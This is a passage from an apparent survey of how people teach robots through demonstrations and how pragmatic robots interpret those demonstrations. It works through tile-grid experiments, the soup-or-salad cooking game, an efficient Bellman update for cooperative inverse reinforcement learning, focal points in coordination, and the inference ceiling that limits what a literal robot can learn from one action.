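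Both groups first practised on all eight reward functions and then learned which colours were safe in each round. The "show" group also learned that another person would watch their moves and use them on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. The grid had to be different because, as Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action*, if the observer only had to repeat the same task, the best demonstration would be simply to do it and let the observer copy.

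People in the "do" group took efficient routes. People in the "show" group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours.

| Average | Do | Show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of visits across the colours (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first coloured tile | 0.82 | 0.87 |
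| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Going back and forth makes sense if the observer allows for mistakes. Suppose a person is choosing between an orange tile and a white one, and the observer's human model has β = 1. Under this model, she steps on orange half the time if it is safe and about 12% of the time if it loses her 2 points. Starting from 1/2, the observer's belief that orange is safe rises to 81% after one step, 95% after two and 99% after three. If the observer thought that she never made mistakes, the first step would prove that orange is safe, and more steps would add no information.

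The two groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps and extra visits to safe tiles carried no penalty. This setting is more favorable to teaching than the paperclip game, where teaching slightly reduced the person's reward.

To check whether people in the "show" group were just moving more randomly, the experimenters fitted both models to each group. Ordinary planning fitted the "do" group better and the showing model fitted the "show" group better, even though the ordinary planning model could include as much randomness as best fitted the data.

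They also ran a standard IRL algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, on the paths. It searches for the feature weights that make the observed path most probable. The algorithm did not account for teaching, and the showing model was not designed for the continuous weights the algorithm uses. The algorithm still recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing than from people who were doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found the same advantage with simulated demonstrators who knew how the robot learned, whereas the people in this experiment were not told how the algorithm worked. Milli and Dragan later reanalysed these paths to compare literal and pragmatic robots.

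### Weighing the lesson against its cost

The showing formula has an odd feature. The person's own reward appears in it only through what the observer infers, so she would cross any number of dangerous tiles if that made the most informative path. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model in which she plans one step at a time and each step earns

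R(s, a; θ) + κ · [b_new(θ) − b(θ)]

where b(θ) is the literal observer's belief in the true θ before the step and b_new(θ) is the belief after it. The number κ sets how much she cares about teaching. If a step on a dangerous tile costs 2 points and would raise the observer's belief by 0.3, it is worth taking only when κ is above about 6.7. A step on a safe tile that raises the belief at all is worth taking for any positive κ. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, the gains in belief add up to the final belief minus the starting one, so only what the observer ends up believing matters. With discounting, she should also teach early.

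Here κ plays much the same role as η in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' rule for choosing demonstrations. Planning over beliefs takes more computation than that rule, but it can produce long, repetitive sequences like the ones people made. When Ho and colleagues fitted the model to the tile data, the belief term significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the "show" group, but for only one in the "do" group.

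*Communication in Action* reports an experiment with 80 people that tested whether people still teach in this way when doing so loses them points. They lost 1 point for every step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a person over the next tile. In some rounds the jumpers were strong and worked three times in four, and in others they were weak and worked one time in four. People in the "show" group had to convey to a partner which kind they had, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

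People who were teaching jumped more often than people who were only doing the task, and more of their jumps were over red tiles. Trying to clear a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so a person who takes the risk gives evidence that the jumper is strong, even if she lands on the tile. The observer can use this evidence only by considering what she was trying to do. A simulated teacher designed for observers who only count successful jumps also jumped more, but took no extra risks. So people seem to count on observers to infer their intentions, and they will give up some points to be understood.

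### What observers learn

In 2018, Ho and colleagues tested whether people learn from teaching by showing all 464 paths from the tile experiment to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. Half of these observers were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe colours. The other half weren't told this. The experimenters varied the instructions separately from the paths, so some observers thought they were being taught when they weren't.

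Paths from the "show" group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, whether or not observers were told that they were being taught. Telling observers that they were being taught multiplied the odds by about 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with a path from the "show" group, or about 77% of the time if only told that they were being taught.

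Showing paths raised observers' confidence by 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the instruction raised it by 3.6. Believing they were being taught therefore raised observers' confidence about as much as actually being taught, but improved their judgements less. There was no sign that the instruction helped more when it was true, but a single study of small effects could easily miss such a difference.

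*Communication in Action* reports this observer study again and adds a new one with the jumper tiles. Among 320 observers, the odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the path came from someone who was showing, but the instruction made no detectable difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that it had little room to help, because there were only two possible answers and the paths already separated them well. Together, the adult studies give good evidence that teachers' paths are more informative, but much weaker evidence that people gain a lot from knowing that someone is teaching them.

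Studies of children have found larger effects. In an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), which *Communication in Action* reanalyses, children saw paperclips stick to a wooden block and then received blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the experimenter had said "Look, watch this" before placing the first block on the paperclips than if she had placed it there without addressing the children or had seemed to drop it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

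The same readiness to learn can mislead. Shafto and colleagues describe a study in which ten-month-old infants watched an adult hide a toy several times under one container and then, in full view, under another. Infants often keep searching under the first container. They made this mistake much less often when the adult had not called their name or made eye contact, perhaps because they had no reason to treat the earlier hidings as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

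### What people want to teach a robot, and when

In all of these experiments, the experimenters decided what the person should teach and gave her one way to do it. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, instead let people describe their own ways of teaching. They showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots learning by trial and error: a cleaning robot that had to avoid vases on its way to an exit, and an arm that had to push a box of medication to a patient. Each person watched three videos of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training, and wrote how they would help it learn, which gave 204 responses in total.

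The researchers sorted the responses into four parts, whose initials give the TOSS framework its name:

| Part | What it covers | Kinds found in the responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | What prompts the person to step in | A lasting pattern or a single event; good or bad; relative to the robot's own progress or to what the task demands |
| Objective | What she wants to change | How the robot moves, what it achieves, or what it knows |
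| Signal | How she would communicate | Praise or criticism, correction, demonstration, information, or deliberate silence |
| Strategy | Her overall approach | Guiding the robot, changing the robot, changing the task, leaving it to explore, or watching a robot that has mastered the task |

A person who sees the robot arm swing wildly might want it to move more precisely and so advise shorter movements. But people don't always see a problem, form a goal and then give advice. Some wanted to prevent mistakes before they had seen any, and others wanted to add a sensor to the robot or remove some of the vases rather than send it a signal.

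This is a much wider range of behaviour than the Bayesian teaching model covers. Demonstration is only one of five signals. Praise and criticism add complications because, as Ho and Griffiths report, people use them to communicate and not simply as rewards. Many people also assumed that the robot could use a plain fact, such as a map of the room, but a learner that accepts only demonstrations cannot.

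How a robot should interpret a person's teaching also depends on timing. In the showing model, the person chooses her path based on what the observer believes. People who watched the robots had to guess from their movements what the robots had learned, and some compared each robot with its own earlier attempts. The same clumsy push might earn praise early on and a correction later. Hilpert and colleagues found that people might stay silent because the robot was doing well, because they wanted it to explore, or because they had run out of ideas, so a robot that always treats silence as approval will sometimes be wrong.

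The framework describes what people say they would do, since none of the participants could intervene. A single researcher did the main coding, though colleagues reviewed it. The researchers used recordings because people who teach a live robot start adapting to its faults, which hides how they would prefer to teach. However, responses to recordings can't show how people behave once a robot responds to them, so Hilpert and colleagues call for larger, interactive studies.

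### From grids to physical robots

A person can demonstrate very precisely by moving a dot around a grid, because she presses a key and the dot goes where she meant it to. She also knows exactly which of eight reward functions she has to convey, and she has practised all of them. When she guides a robot arm, her demonstration also includes a grip, a speed and a path through space, and she may not have thought of any of these as part of the lesson.

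In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) examined how much such details matter. They scripted sets of 30 simulated demonstrations of grasping an object or inserting a peg, all of them successful. In some sets the path, the angle of contact and the timing were consistent, while in others one of the three varied. This variation lowered the trained robots' success rate by an average of 70 percentage points.

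They then worked with 20 novices and a physical Franka arm. Ten practised with a headset that displayed a corridor for the path, marks for where to grip and a bar for speed. The other ten practised the same number of demonstrations without these cues. All of them then recorded new demonstrations with no cues. Robots that learned from the headset group's demonstrations had a success rate 63 percentage points higher on average with simple blocks and 55 points higher on a longer task. When the same people returned two months later, without any refresher, the headset group still led by 24 points on a task with an obstacle and by 39 points on average with various fruits.

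Good teachers varied their paths in the tile experiment and kept them the same here, but the two results are compatible because the learners had different tasks. The IRL algorithm had to infer a reward function, so each additional safe colour gave it new information. Sun and colleagues' robot learned to map sensor readings directly to movements, and then had to perform the task it had been shown. *Communication in Action* would predict that the best demonstration for such a robot is simply to do the task the same way each time. A person who wanders to be helpful, as people did on the tiles, might well make it perform worse.

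As in the grids, a successful demonstration can still be a poor lesson, and people can change their demonstrations to help a learner. The changes they make by instinct probably suit a human observer, or a robot that infers goals in a similar way. For Sun and colleagues' robot, experts first had to work out the right changes and build them into the cues, and the untrained group's 90 practice demonstrations did not make up for the lack of that guidance.

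Experiments with physical robots also tend to be small. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared moving a robot arm by hand, steering it with a joystick and directing it with gestures. Eight people gave its 168 demonstrations after receiving practical guidelines, such as keeping a cable in contact with its fixtures while wrapping it. Neither this study nor Sun and colleagues' compared people asked to show a task with people asked only to do it, so how much the two differ on a physical robot is still unknown.

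## How a robot should interpret an action chosen to inform it

A person who chooses an action to inform a robot has to predict how the robot will interpret it. Suppose she puts tomatoes on the counter because she expects the robot to conclude that she wants soup. That conclusion is right only if someone who wanted another dish would have done something else. But that person's choice would also depend on what she expected the robot to conclude. So what an action means and how the robot should respond to it depend on each other.

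The showing model avoids an infinite regress by assuming that the person reasons about a literal observer. But a pragmatic robot is not a literal observer, and a person who knows this may choose her actions differently. The robot then needs a belief about θ, the person needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator avoids the regress, but only if both players are perfectly rational and can agree on their policies before the game. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) looked for a solution that would work for people who make mistakes.

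*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* defines a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium as a way for the person to choose actions, paired with a way for the robot to interpret them. Her choices must make sense given how the robot will interpret them, and the robot's interpretation must be accurate given how she chooses. The idea comes from Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching. Here, though, the person teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot will earn her more reward.

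### Solving for choices and beliefs together

In each turn, the robot begins an action, and the person sees it before choosing her own. Fisac and colleagues assume this order because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the two can expect if they take actions a_H and a_R in state s while the robot's belief is b. Q depends on b because the robot will be more useful later if it has the right idea of what she wants.

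The person chooses by the Boltzmann rule:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)) / [sum over all a_H′ of exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H′, a_R; θ))]

The human here is pedagogic because her Q includes everything the robot will do after seeing her action, so an action that corrects a mistaken robot is worth more to her. A literal human's Q does not depend on the robot's belief.

When the robot sees her action, it updates its belief from b to b_new by Bayes' rule, using her actual choice rule as its model of how she chooses actions. A robot that interprets her actions this way is called pragmatic.

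The robot doesn't know θ, so it takes the action with the highest expected value. That is the a_R that maximises

[sum over all θ and a_H of b(θ) · P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)].

Since Q covers later turns as well, the robot may prefer an action that gives her a chance to show what she wants.

The last equation is a Bellman equation, which breaks the value of acting now into the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows:

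Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b_new, a_H′, a_R′; θ)]

Here s′ is the next state, a_R′ is the robot's best action in it, and E averages over s′ and over her next action a_H′, which she again chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

In an ordinary POMDP, the belief update for each observation is known in advance, so the planner only has to compute values. Here, the belief update depends on her choice probabilities, which depend on Q, which in turn depends on the updated belief. The planner therefore has to solve for the values and the belief update together.

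The planner can do this by working backwards from the last turn. The robot has nothing left to learn after that turn, so Q is just the reward, and the person's choices follow directly from it. One turn earlier, the planner already has the value of each possible belief on the last turn, but it still has to find choice probabilities and a belief update that are consistent with each other. It then repeats this for each earlier turn.

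The equations assume that the person knows the robot's belief or can infer it from the robot's past actions. Fisac and colleagues treat her errors about that belief as part of the noise in her choices.

### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with a person and a robot cooking together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toast and chopped spinach. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, and the person cannot tell the robot the recipe directly.

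In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A literal robot doesn't learn enough from this to change its mind, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she had wanted salad she would have added the spinach, so she must want soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on how the robot interprets them.

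A simpler version of the example can be checked by hand. Suppose the tomatoes are chopped and the toast is ready. She can add spinach or wait, and then the robot has one action left. The right meal is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to her wanting soup.

A literal robot expects her to act as if it already knew the recipe. If she wants soup, she has to wait. If she wants salad, she can add the spinach or leave it to the robot, so the robot expects her to wait half the time. When she waits, the robot's belief in soup rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3. Salad is still more likely, so the robot adds spinach.

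For the pragmatic robot, start with a guess and check whether it is consistent. Guess that the robot will make soup if she waits. Waiting is then worth 1 to someone who wants soup and 0 to someone who wants salad, and adding spinach is worth the reverse. With β = 5, each of them takes the right action 99.3% of the time. The robot's belief in soup after she waits is therefore

0.2 × 0.993 / (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.007), or about 97%.

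Making soup is the right response, so the guess that waiting means soup is consistent. With β = 1, however, the person takes the right action only 73% of the time, whichever dish she wants. After she waits, the probability that she wants soup is only 40%, so the robot should make salad, which contradicts the guess. In this example, waiting can mean soup only if β is above about 1.4.

A second guess is consistent for any β. Suppose the robot will make salad even if she waits. She then gets salad whatever she does, so she has no reason to prefer one action and might as well toss a coin. Waiting therefore carries no information, the robot's belief that she wants soup stays at 0.2, and it is right to make salad. This solution produces the right meal 80% of the time, compared with 99% for the first solution at β = 5.

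Fisac and colleagues also simulated a kitchen with four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start. They compared the equilibrium with standard IRL, in which the person acts as an expert and ignores what the robot infers. These are the percentages of meals that came out right:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
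| Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At β = 1, neither pair scores much above the 25% expected from guessing the recipe at random. A person who makes that many mistakes can't signal clearly, and she also spoils some meals directly. At β = 2.5, the equilibrium already does about as well as IRL does with a person who never makes a mistake.

Both the person's behaviour and the robot's interpretation differ between the two rows, so the table can't show how much each contributes. Later simulations that varied them separately suggest that the person's behaviour matters more.

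### Planning around a person who knows what she wants

Fisac and colleagues solved their two-recipe example by dividing the possible beliefs into a grid, which is slow and only approximate. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues present a better method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

At every step, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| options, because it chooses the robot's action and a decision rule that assigns the person an action for each possible θ. Malik and colleagues noticed that the planner can ignore most of these rules. The person knows θ, so once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can compute which action is best for her. That leaves only the robot's |A_R| actions to choose among. With four actions for each player and ten recipes, the number of options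 falls from about four million to four.

The method works with conditional plans. A plan σ consists of an action a_R for the robot now and, for each action a_H she might take, a further plan v(a_H) to follow afterwards. The planner works backwards, so it has already computed the value α of each further plan for every combination of world state and θ. Write s for such a combination. The value to her of taking a_H is then

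Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = [sum over s′ of T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)],

where T is the probability of reaching s′. The modified Bellman update assumes that she takes the best action:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · [maximum over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H, σ)]

The circularity disappears because a plan specifies the robot's responses without depending on its belief. The robot uses its belief only at the end, to pick the plan with the highest average value. Malik and colleagues proved that this gives the robot an optimal policy when the person is rational.

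To allow for the person's mistakes, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over her possible actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. It can use the Boltzmann rule or any other model in which her choices depend on the values Q_H.

In the cut-down kitchen, the robot has two sensible plans, which differ in what it does if she waits. If she adds spinach, it leaves the salad as it is. At a belief of 0.2 in soup, the plans have these average values:

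| If she waits, the robot | β = 1 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes soup | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Makes salad | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These are the two consistent solutions from before, except that the first stops being consistent at low β. Comparing the plans by value identifies the better one in each column, whereas the second plan would pass a consistency check in every column.

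The modified version of value iteration is much faster than the standard one, which works out the value of every plan that might be optimal. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard version took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the standard version ran out of memory, while the modified one took 0.31 seconds for six. With three ingredients, the standard version hadn't finished after two hours, and the modified one took five seconds.

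Malik and colleagues also built the update into approximate planners, which consider only a sample of beliefs or possible futures. This let them solve a kitchen problem with about ten billion states. But planning took up to two hours for a simulated rover that shared control with a person on a five-by-five grid with four rocks to sample, where the rover and the person each took two steps per turn. Each planning step takes much less computation with the update, but the number of plans still grows quickly with the number of actions and turns. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still considered such planning too slow for a robot to do while it works, and proposed a method that needs only one round of reasoning in certain games.

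In the larger kitchens, the person's behaviour would look odd to anyone who didn't know she was teaching. In one, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A literal human who wants a sandwich prepares meat or bread, and one who wants soup might prepare any of the three, so the robot is often still unsure after her first action. In the optimal solution, the person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich.

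Doing nothing gets her no closer to a sandwich, but the robot can infer that she wants one because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, waiting meant soup, but the robot reasoned the same way, by considering what she would have done if she had wanted the other dish. In these simulations, the optimal solution always produced the right meal, while IRL failed up to half the time.

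### A pilot study with people

An appendix to the same paper reports a small test of whether this works with real people. Twelve people each cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one using IRL. There were three ingredients and two turns, and the robot moved first in each turn. No one could finish a recipe without the robot's help. Each person did the task four times with each robot, as the number of possible recipes rose from two to five. Half the people started with the pragmatic robot and half with the IRL robot.

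Malik and colleagues told the participants which robot was which, describing the pragmatic one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could.

Overall, people prepared the right recipe slightly more often with the pragmatic robot, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.08). The advantage depended on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. This makes sense because a robot has more to gain from a clear signal when there are more recipes to tell apart. However, each person did the five-recipe task only once with each robot, so this result rests on 12 attempts per robot.

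Participants' opinions of the two robots differed more than their results with them. Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with. Participants also rated it higher for trust, capability and how smoothly the team worked. The robots' labels may have influenced these ratings, because "student" suggests a more attentive partner than "observer".

Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If most people did this, the two robots were interpreting much the same behaviour, and the pilot was a fair test of how well pragmatic interpretation works when people teach. It couldn't reliably show whether people teach without prompting, because the instructions had raised the idea of teaching.

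The appendix's conclusion that there is strong evidence for the pragmatic robot seems too generous, and the main text's "very preliminary" fits better. The participants were all between 18 and 25, and ten had a technical background. The task also had only two turns, so they never had to keep teaching through a long task.

### When a signal could mean more than one thing

In the cut-down kitchen, the two consistent solutions had different values, so a planner could choose between them. In other problems, the best solutions are equally good. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a robot for a blue or a red object by pressing a blue or a red button. It seems natural for the blue button to mean the blue object, but the reverse also works. If she expects the robot to bring the red object when she presses blue, she will press blue whenever she wants red, and the robot will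 be right to bring the red object. Both conventions are equilibria, like the two codes on Hadfield-Menell's lava map, and the equations give no reason to prefer either.

A person might also use the same signal for two different goals. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) describes Fisac and colleagues' method as having the person take the most favoured action for each goal, and objects that different goals then needn't lead to different actions. Suppose the objects are blue and purple. The blue button is the closest match for the blue object and perhaps for the purple one too, so she might press blue for both. If she and the robot reasoned further about each other, they might settle on red for purple, because blue already signals the blue object. This matters less in an assistance game than in pure communication, because the robot only has to distinguish goals that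 require it to act differently.

Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on focal points. This is the economist Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that stand out to people who have to coordinate without communicating, such as meeting at noon. If a person and a robot both find blue-for-blue the obvious choice, they don't need to discuss it.

Focal points help, but they are not very reliable when there are many options. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people in the United States to name, for example, any city or any colour. Two people chosen at random agreed 14% of the time when they only had to give a valid answer, and 31% of the time when they earned a bonus for matching someone else. So people do look for the answer that others will pick, but most pairs still failed to match. Matching on one of two coloured buttons is much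 easier than matching on a city, but matching on a joystick direction might not be, because a joystick can point in any direction.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* reports another weakness. Obvious labels helped people coordinate when both would earn the same, but lost much of their effect when their payoffs differed even slightly. This should be less of a problem in an assistance game, because both players receive the same reward.

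The robot must also find the same things obvious as the person does. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same language model matched each other 72% of the time, far more often than people did. But the main experiment didn't pair models with people, and a model can agree with its copies on an answer that few people would choose.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice coordination questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier studies. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to pick central options while people used a wider range of cues. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose whichever option came first in a randomly ordered list. Asking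 the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above.

Designers can instead have the robot avoid arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Matching earns them 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Two agents that train together soon agree on one of the 1-point levers, but agents from separate training runs usually pick different ones. If nothing distinguishes the nine levers, strangers who choose among them match one time in nine and average 0.11 points, so they would do much better to both choose the tenth and earn 0.9.

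Hu and colleagues' method trains an agent with a partner that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game, so only choices like the 0.9 lever work well. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained this way also scored higher with human partners in a preliminary test.

For the buttons, this approach would favour a slightly slower signal that needs no convention, such as reaching towards the object. But an agent that ignores labels also ignores the colours, which a person would rely on. If she has only the buttons, the agent can do no better than chance. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that the method can also leave several equally good policies, so the players need a shared rule for breaking ties. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses what both players are attending to as an additional cue.

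Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the literal human as the focal point. The person and the robot both start from what she would do if she were only pursuing her goal, and small differences in that behaviour determine what each action comes to mean. This works for soup and salad, where spinach is useful for one dish and ruins the other. It gives no way to choose between the buttons, because a literal human has no reason to prefer either.

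If the robot already has a convention, it can teach that convention to the person. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, studied people steering a robot arm by joystick towards one of several objects. A person who wants a notepad will probably push straight towards it, but if a marker pen is beside it, the robot may not be able to infer which object she wants. It could infer this sooner if she pushed to the side of the notepad away from the marker.

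The robot estimates the person's goal and considers only movements that make good progress towards it. From these, it chooses the movement that would have most increased its estimate of that goal's probability if the person had commanded it. The arm therefore exaggerates its path, and the person can copy the exaggeration next time.

In a study with 27 people, those who used this robot followed its convention more successfully than those who learned by trial and error. They also did better than people with written instructions in two of three arrangements of the objects. The advantage remained when the convention was deliberately unintuitive, with small side-to-side movements for a drawer and larger ones for a soup can.

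People did not apply what they had learned to a new arrangement, where the robot's confidence in the right object rose by only 2 to 4%. The robot gave no assistance in that part of the study, so people may have seen no reason to exaggerate. One of the nine people who used the exaggerating robot never adapted to it and kept pushing the joystick the opposite way to cancel its movements. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest that a written explanation of why the arm was moving that way might have helped.

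## When a literal robot cannot be put right by what the person does

In the cut-down kitchen, when a person who wanted soup waited, the literal robot's probability that she wanted soup rose only from 1/5 to 1/3. The robot already assumed that she never made mistakes, so assuming she was more skilled would not have helped. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved in July 2026 that this is a general limit on what a literal robot can learn from one action.

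### The inference ceiling

Their example is a building game modelled on Tetris. Two blocks are in place and two remain. The person places one, and the robot sees where it goes before placing the other. Each block can go on the side or on top. Shape A needs both blocks on the side. Shape B needs one on the side and one on top, and it doesn't matter who places which. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1, which gives these totals:

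| Person's block, then robot's | If she wants A | If she wants B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants A has one best action, which is to put her block on the side. If she wants B, both actions are equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. Let b be the robot's starting belief that she wants A. After it sees her put a block on the side, Bayes' rule gives

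b × 1 / [b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2] = 2b / (1 + b).

If b = 0.2, the new belief is 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. A robot that expects her to make mistakes would have a lower belief, because someone who wants A would then sometimes choose the top. As β grows, those mistakes disappear and the belief rises towards 1/3. It can't go any higher, because even a perfectly rational person who wants B would choose the side half the time.

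More generally, suppose the true goal has k best actions, the rival goal has m, and the person takes an action that is best for both. With only these two goals, the literal robot's belief can rise no higher than

m · b / [m · b + k · (1 − b)].

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this the inference ceiling. It is always below 1 unless the robot was already certain. If both goals have the same number of best actions, the robot learns nothing. If the true goal has one best action and the rival has ten, a belief of 0.2 in the true goal can rise to 0.71, because someone with the rival goal would have been unlikely to pick that action.

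A belief of 1/3 is too low to get the person what she wants. If the robot's belief in A is p after she chooses the side, putting its own block on the side is worth 2p on average and putting it on top is worth 2(1 − p). The robot therefore chooses the side only if p is above 1/2, which requires its starting belief b to be above 1/3. With b at 0.2, it puts its block on top and completes shape B.

If she tries to surprise the robot by putting her own block on top, it becomes certain that she wants B, because no literal human who wants A would do that. It then puts its block on the side, which completes shape B again. When b is below 1/3, the robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does.

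The ceiling applies to each action separately. If she could make several such choices before the robot had to act, each choice of the side would double the odds of A. The robot's belief in A would go from 0.2 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 2/3, so three choices would be enough. The ceiling therefore does the most harm when the robot has to act soon or when its actions are hard to undo.

### Reasoning one level at a time

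Fisac and colleagues solved for the person's choices and the robot's interpretation together. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac built them up one level at a time, starting from the literal human. We can work through the levels for the block game with b = 0.2.

*The person acting alone (H0).* She puts her block on the side if she wants A, and in either place if she wants B.

The *literal robot (R1)* expects the person to act as H0. It assigns A a probability of 1/3 if she chooses the side and 0 if she chooses the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also assume that it responds a little randomly, by a Boltzmann rule with its own coefficient β_R. With β_R = 1, it puts its block on the side 34% of the time after she chooses the side. After she chooses the top, it mistakenly chooses the top too 12% of the time.

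*The person who anticipates that robot (H2).* She compares the average totals that her two actions would lead to:

| Her block | If she wants A | If she wants B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The person should choose the side if she wants A and the top if she wants B. The two actions were equally good for B when she ignored the robot. When she takes the robot into account, the top is better because it makes the literal robot sure that she wants B, and so less likely to put its block in the wrong place.

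The pragmatic robot (R3) expects such a person. She would have chosen the top if she wanted B, so when she chooses the side, the robot concludes that she wants A. It puts its own block on the side too, which earns her the full 2 points.

The small amount of randomness at the second level is essential. When b is below 1/3, a literal robot that never slipped would complete shape B every time. H2 would then get the same total from both actions, whichever shape she wanted, and the robot would learn nothing from her choice. The same problem occurs in the second solution to the kitchen example, where the robot makes salad regardless. Allowing for slips gives H2 a slight reason to prefer one action, which is enough if she is perfectly rational.

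The pragmatic robot doesn't itself have to act randomly. The person and the robot also don't have to agree on the value of β_R, because in this game each action has the same meaning for every positive value.

But β_R matters a great deal if she is less than perfectly rational. With β_R = 1 and a starting belief of 0.2, this is how strongly the pragmatic robot believes in A after she chooses the side:

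| The β it assumes for her | Belief in A |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 95% |
| Perfectly rational | 100% |

At β = 1, the pragmatic robot is below the literal robot's ceiling of 33%. It builds the right shape only once β reaches about 2.7. If β_R is 10 instead of 1, the literal robot makes mistakes so rarely that H2's two actions differ in value by only about 0.0025, and she needs a β of about 545. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, the β she needs grows exponentially with β_R. It also becomes very large as β_R approaches 0, because a robot that acts almost at random hardly responds to what she does. A designer who wants the method to work with real people would therefore choose a moderate β_R.

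The pragmatic robot's certainty is also justified only if the person reasons the way it expects. A literal human who wants B will put her block on the side half the time, and the robot will then build A.

### When one round is enough

The person could then anticipate the pragmatic robot. Stopping after one round does not guarantee the best strategies in general, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it does in games they call action-separable.

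Whether a game is action-separable depends on the current state and the robot's starting belief. The definition takes the limit in which the person and the literal robot she reasons about both become perfectly rational, and it has two conditions:

- **Every goal has its own actions.** No action that is best for H2 under one goal is also best for her under another.
- **Signalling is free.** Take any goal and any of H2's best actions for it. After that action, a robot that knows the goal can still earn her as much in total as the two could have earned if it had known the goal from the start.

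The block game meets both conditions. The side belongs to A and the top belongs to B, and each can lead to the full 2 points.

Under the first condition, the pragmatic robot can infer exactly which goal she has from her action. Under the second, she and the robot can then earn as much reward as if it had known her goal from the start. No pair of strategies can do better, so these are optimal, and further rounds of reasoning can't improve on them. Because both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the strategies are also an equilibrium.

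This holds however long the task lasts. Once the robot knows the goal, the rest of the task is ordinary planning with a known reward function.

Their procedure, called Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions and finds the strategies at the same time. For each action the person could take, it computes the literal robot's resulting belief and response, which gives H2's value for every combination of action and goal. It then assigns each goal its best actions. If an action is already assigned to another goal, or would reduce her reward, the procedure reports that the game is not action-separable and returns no strategy.

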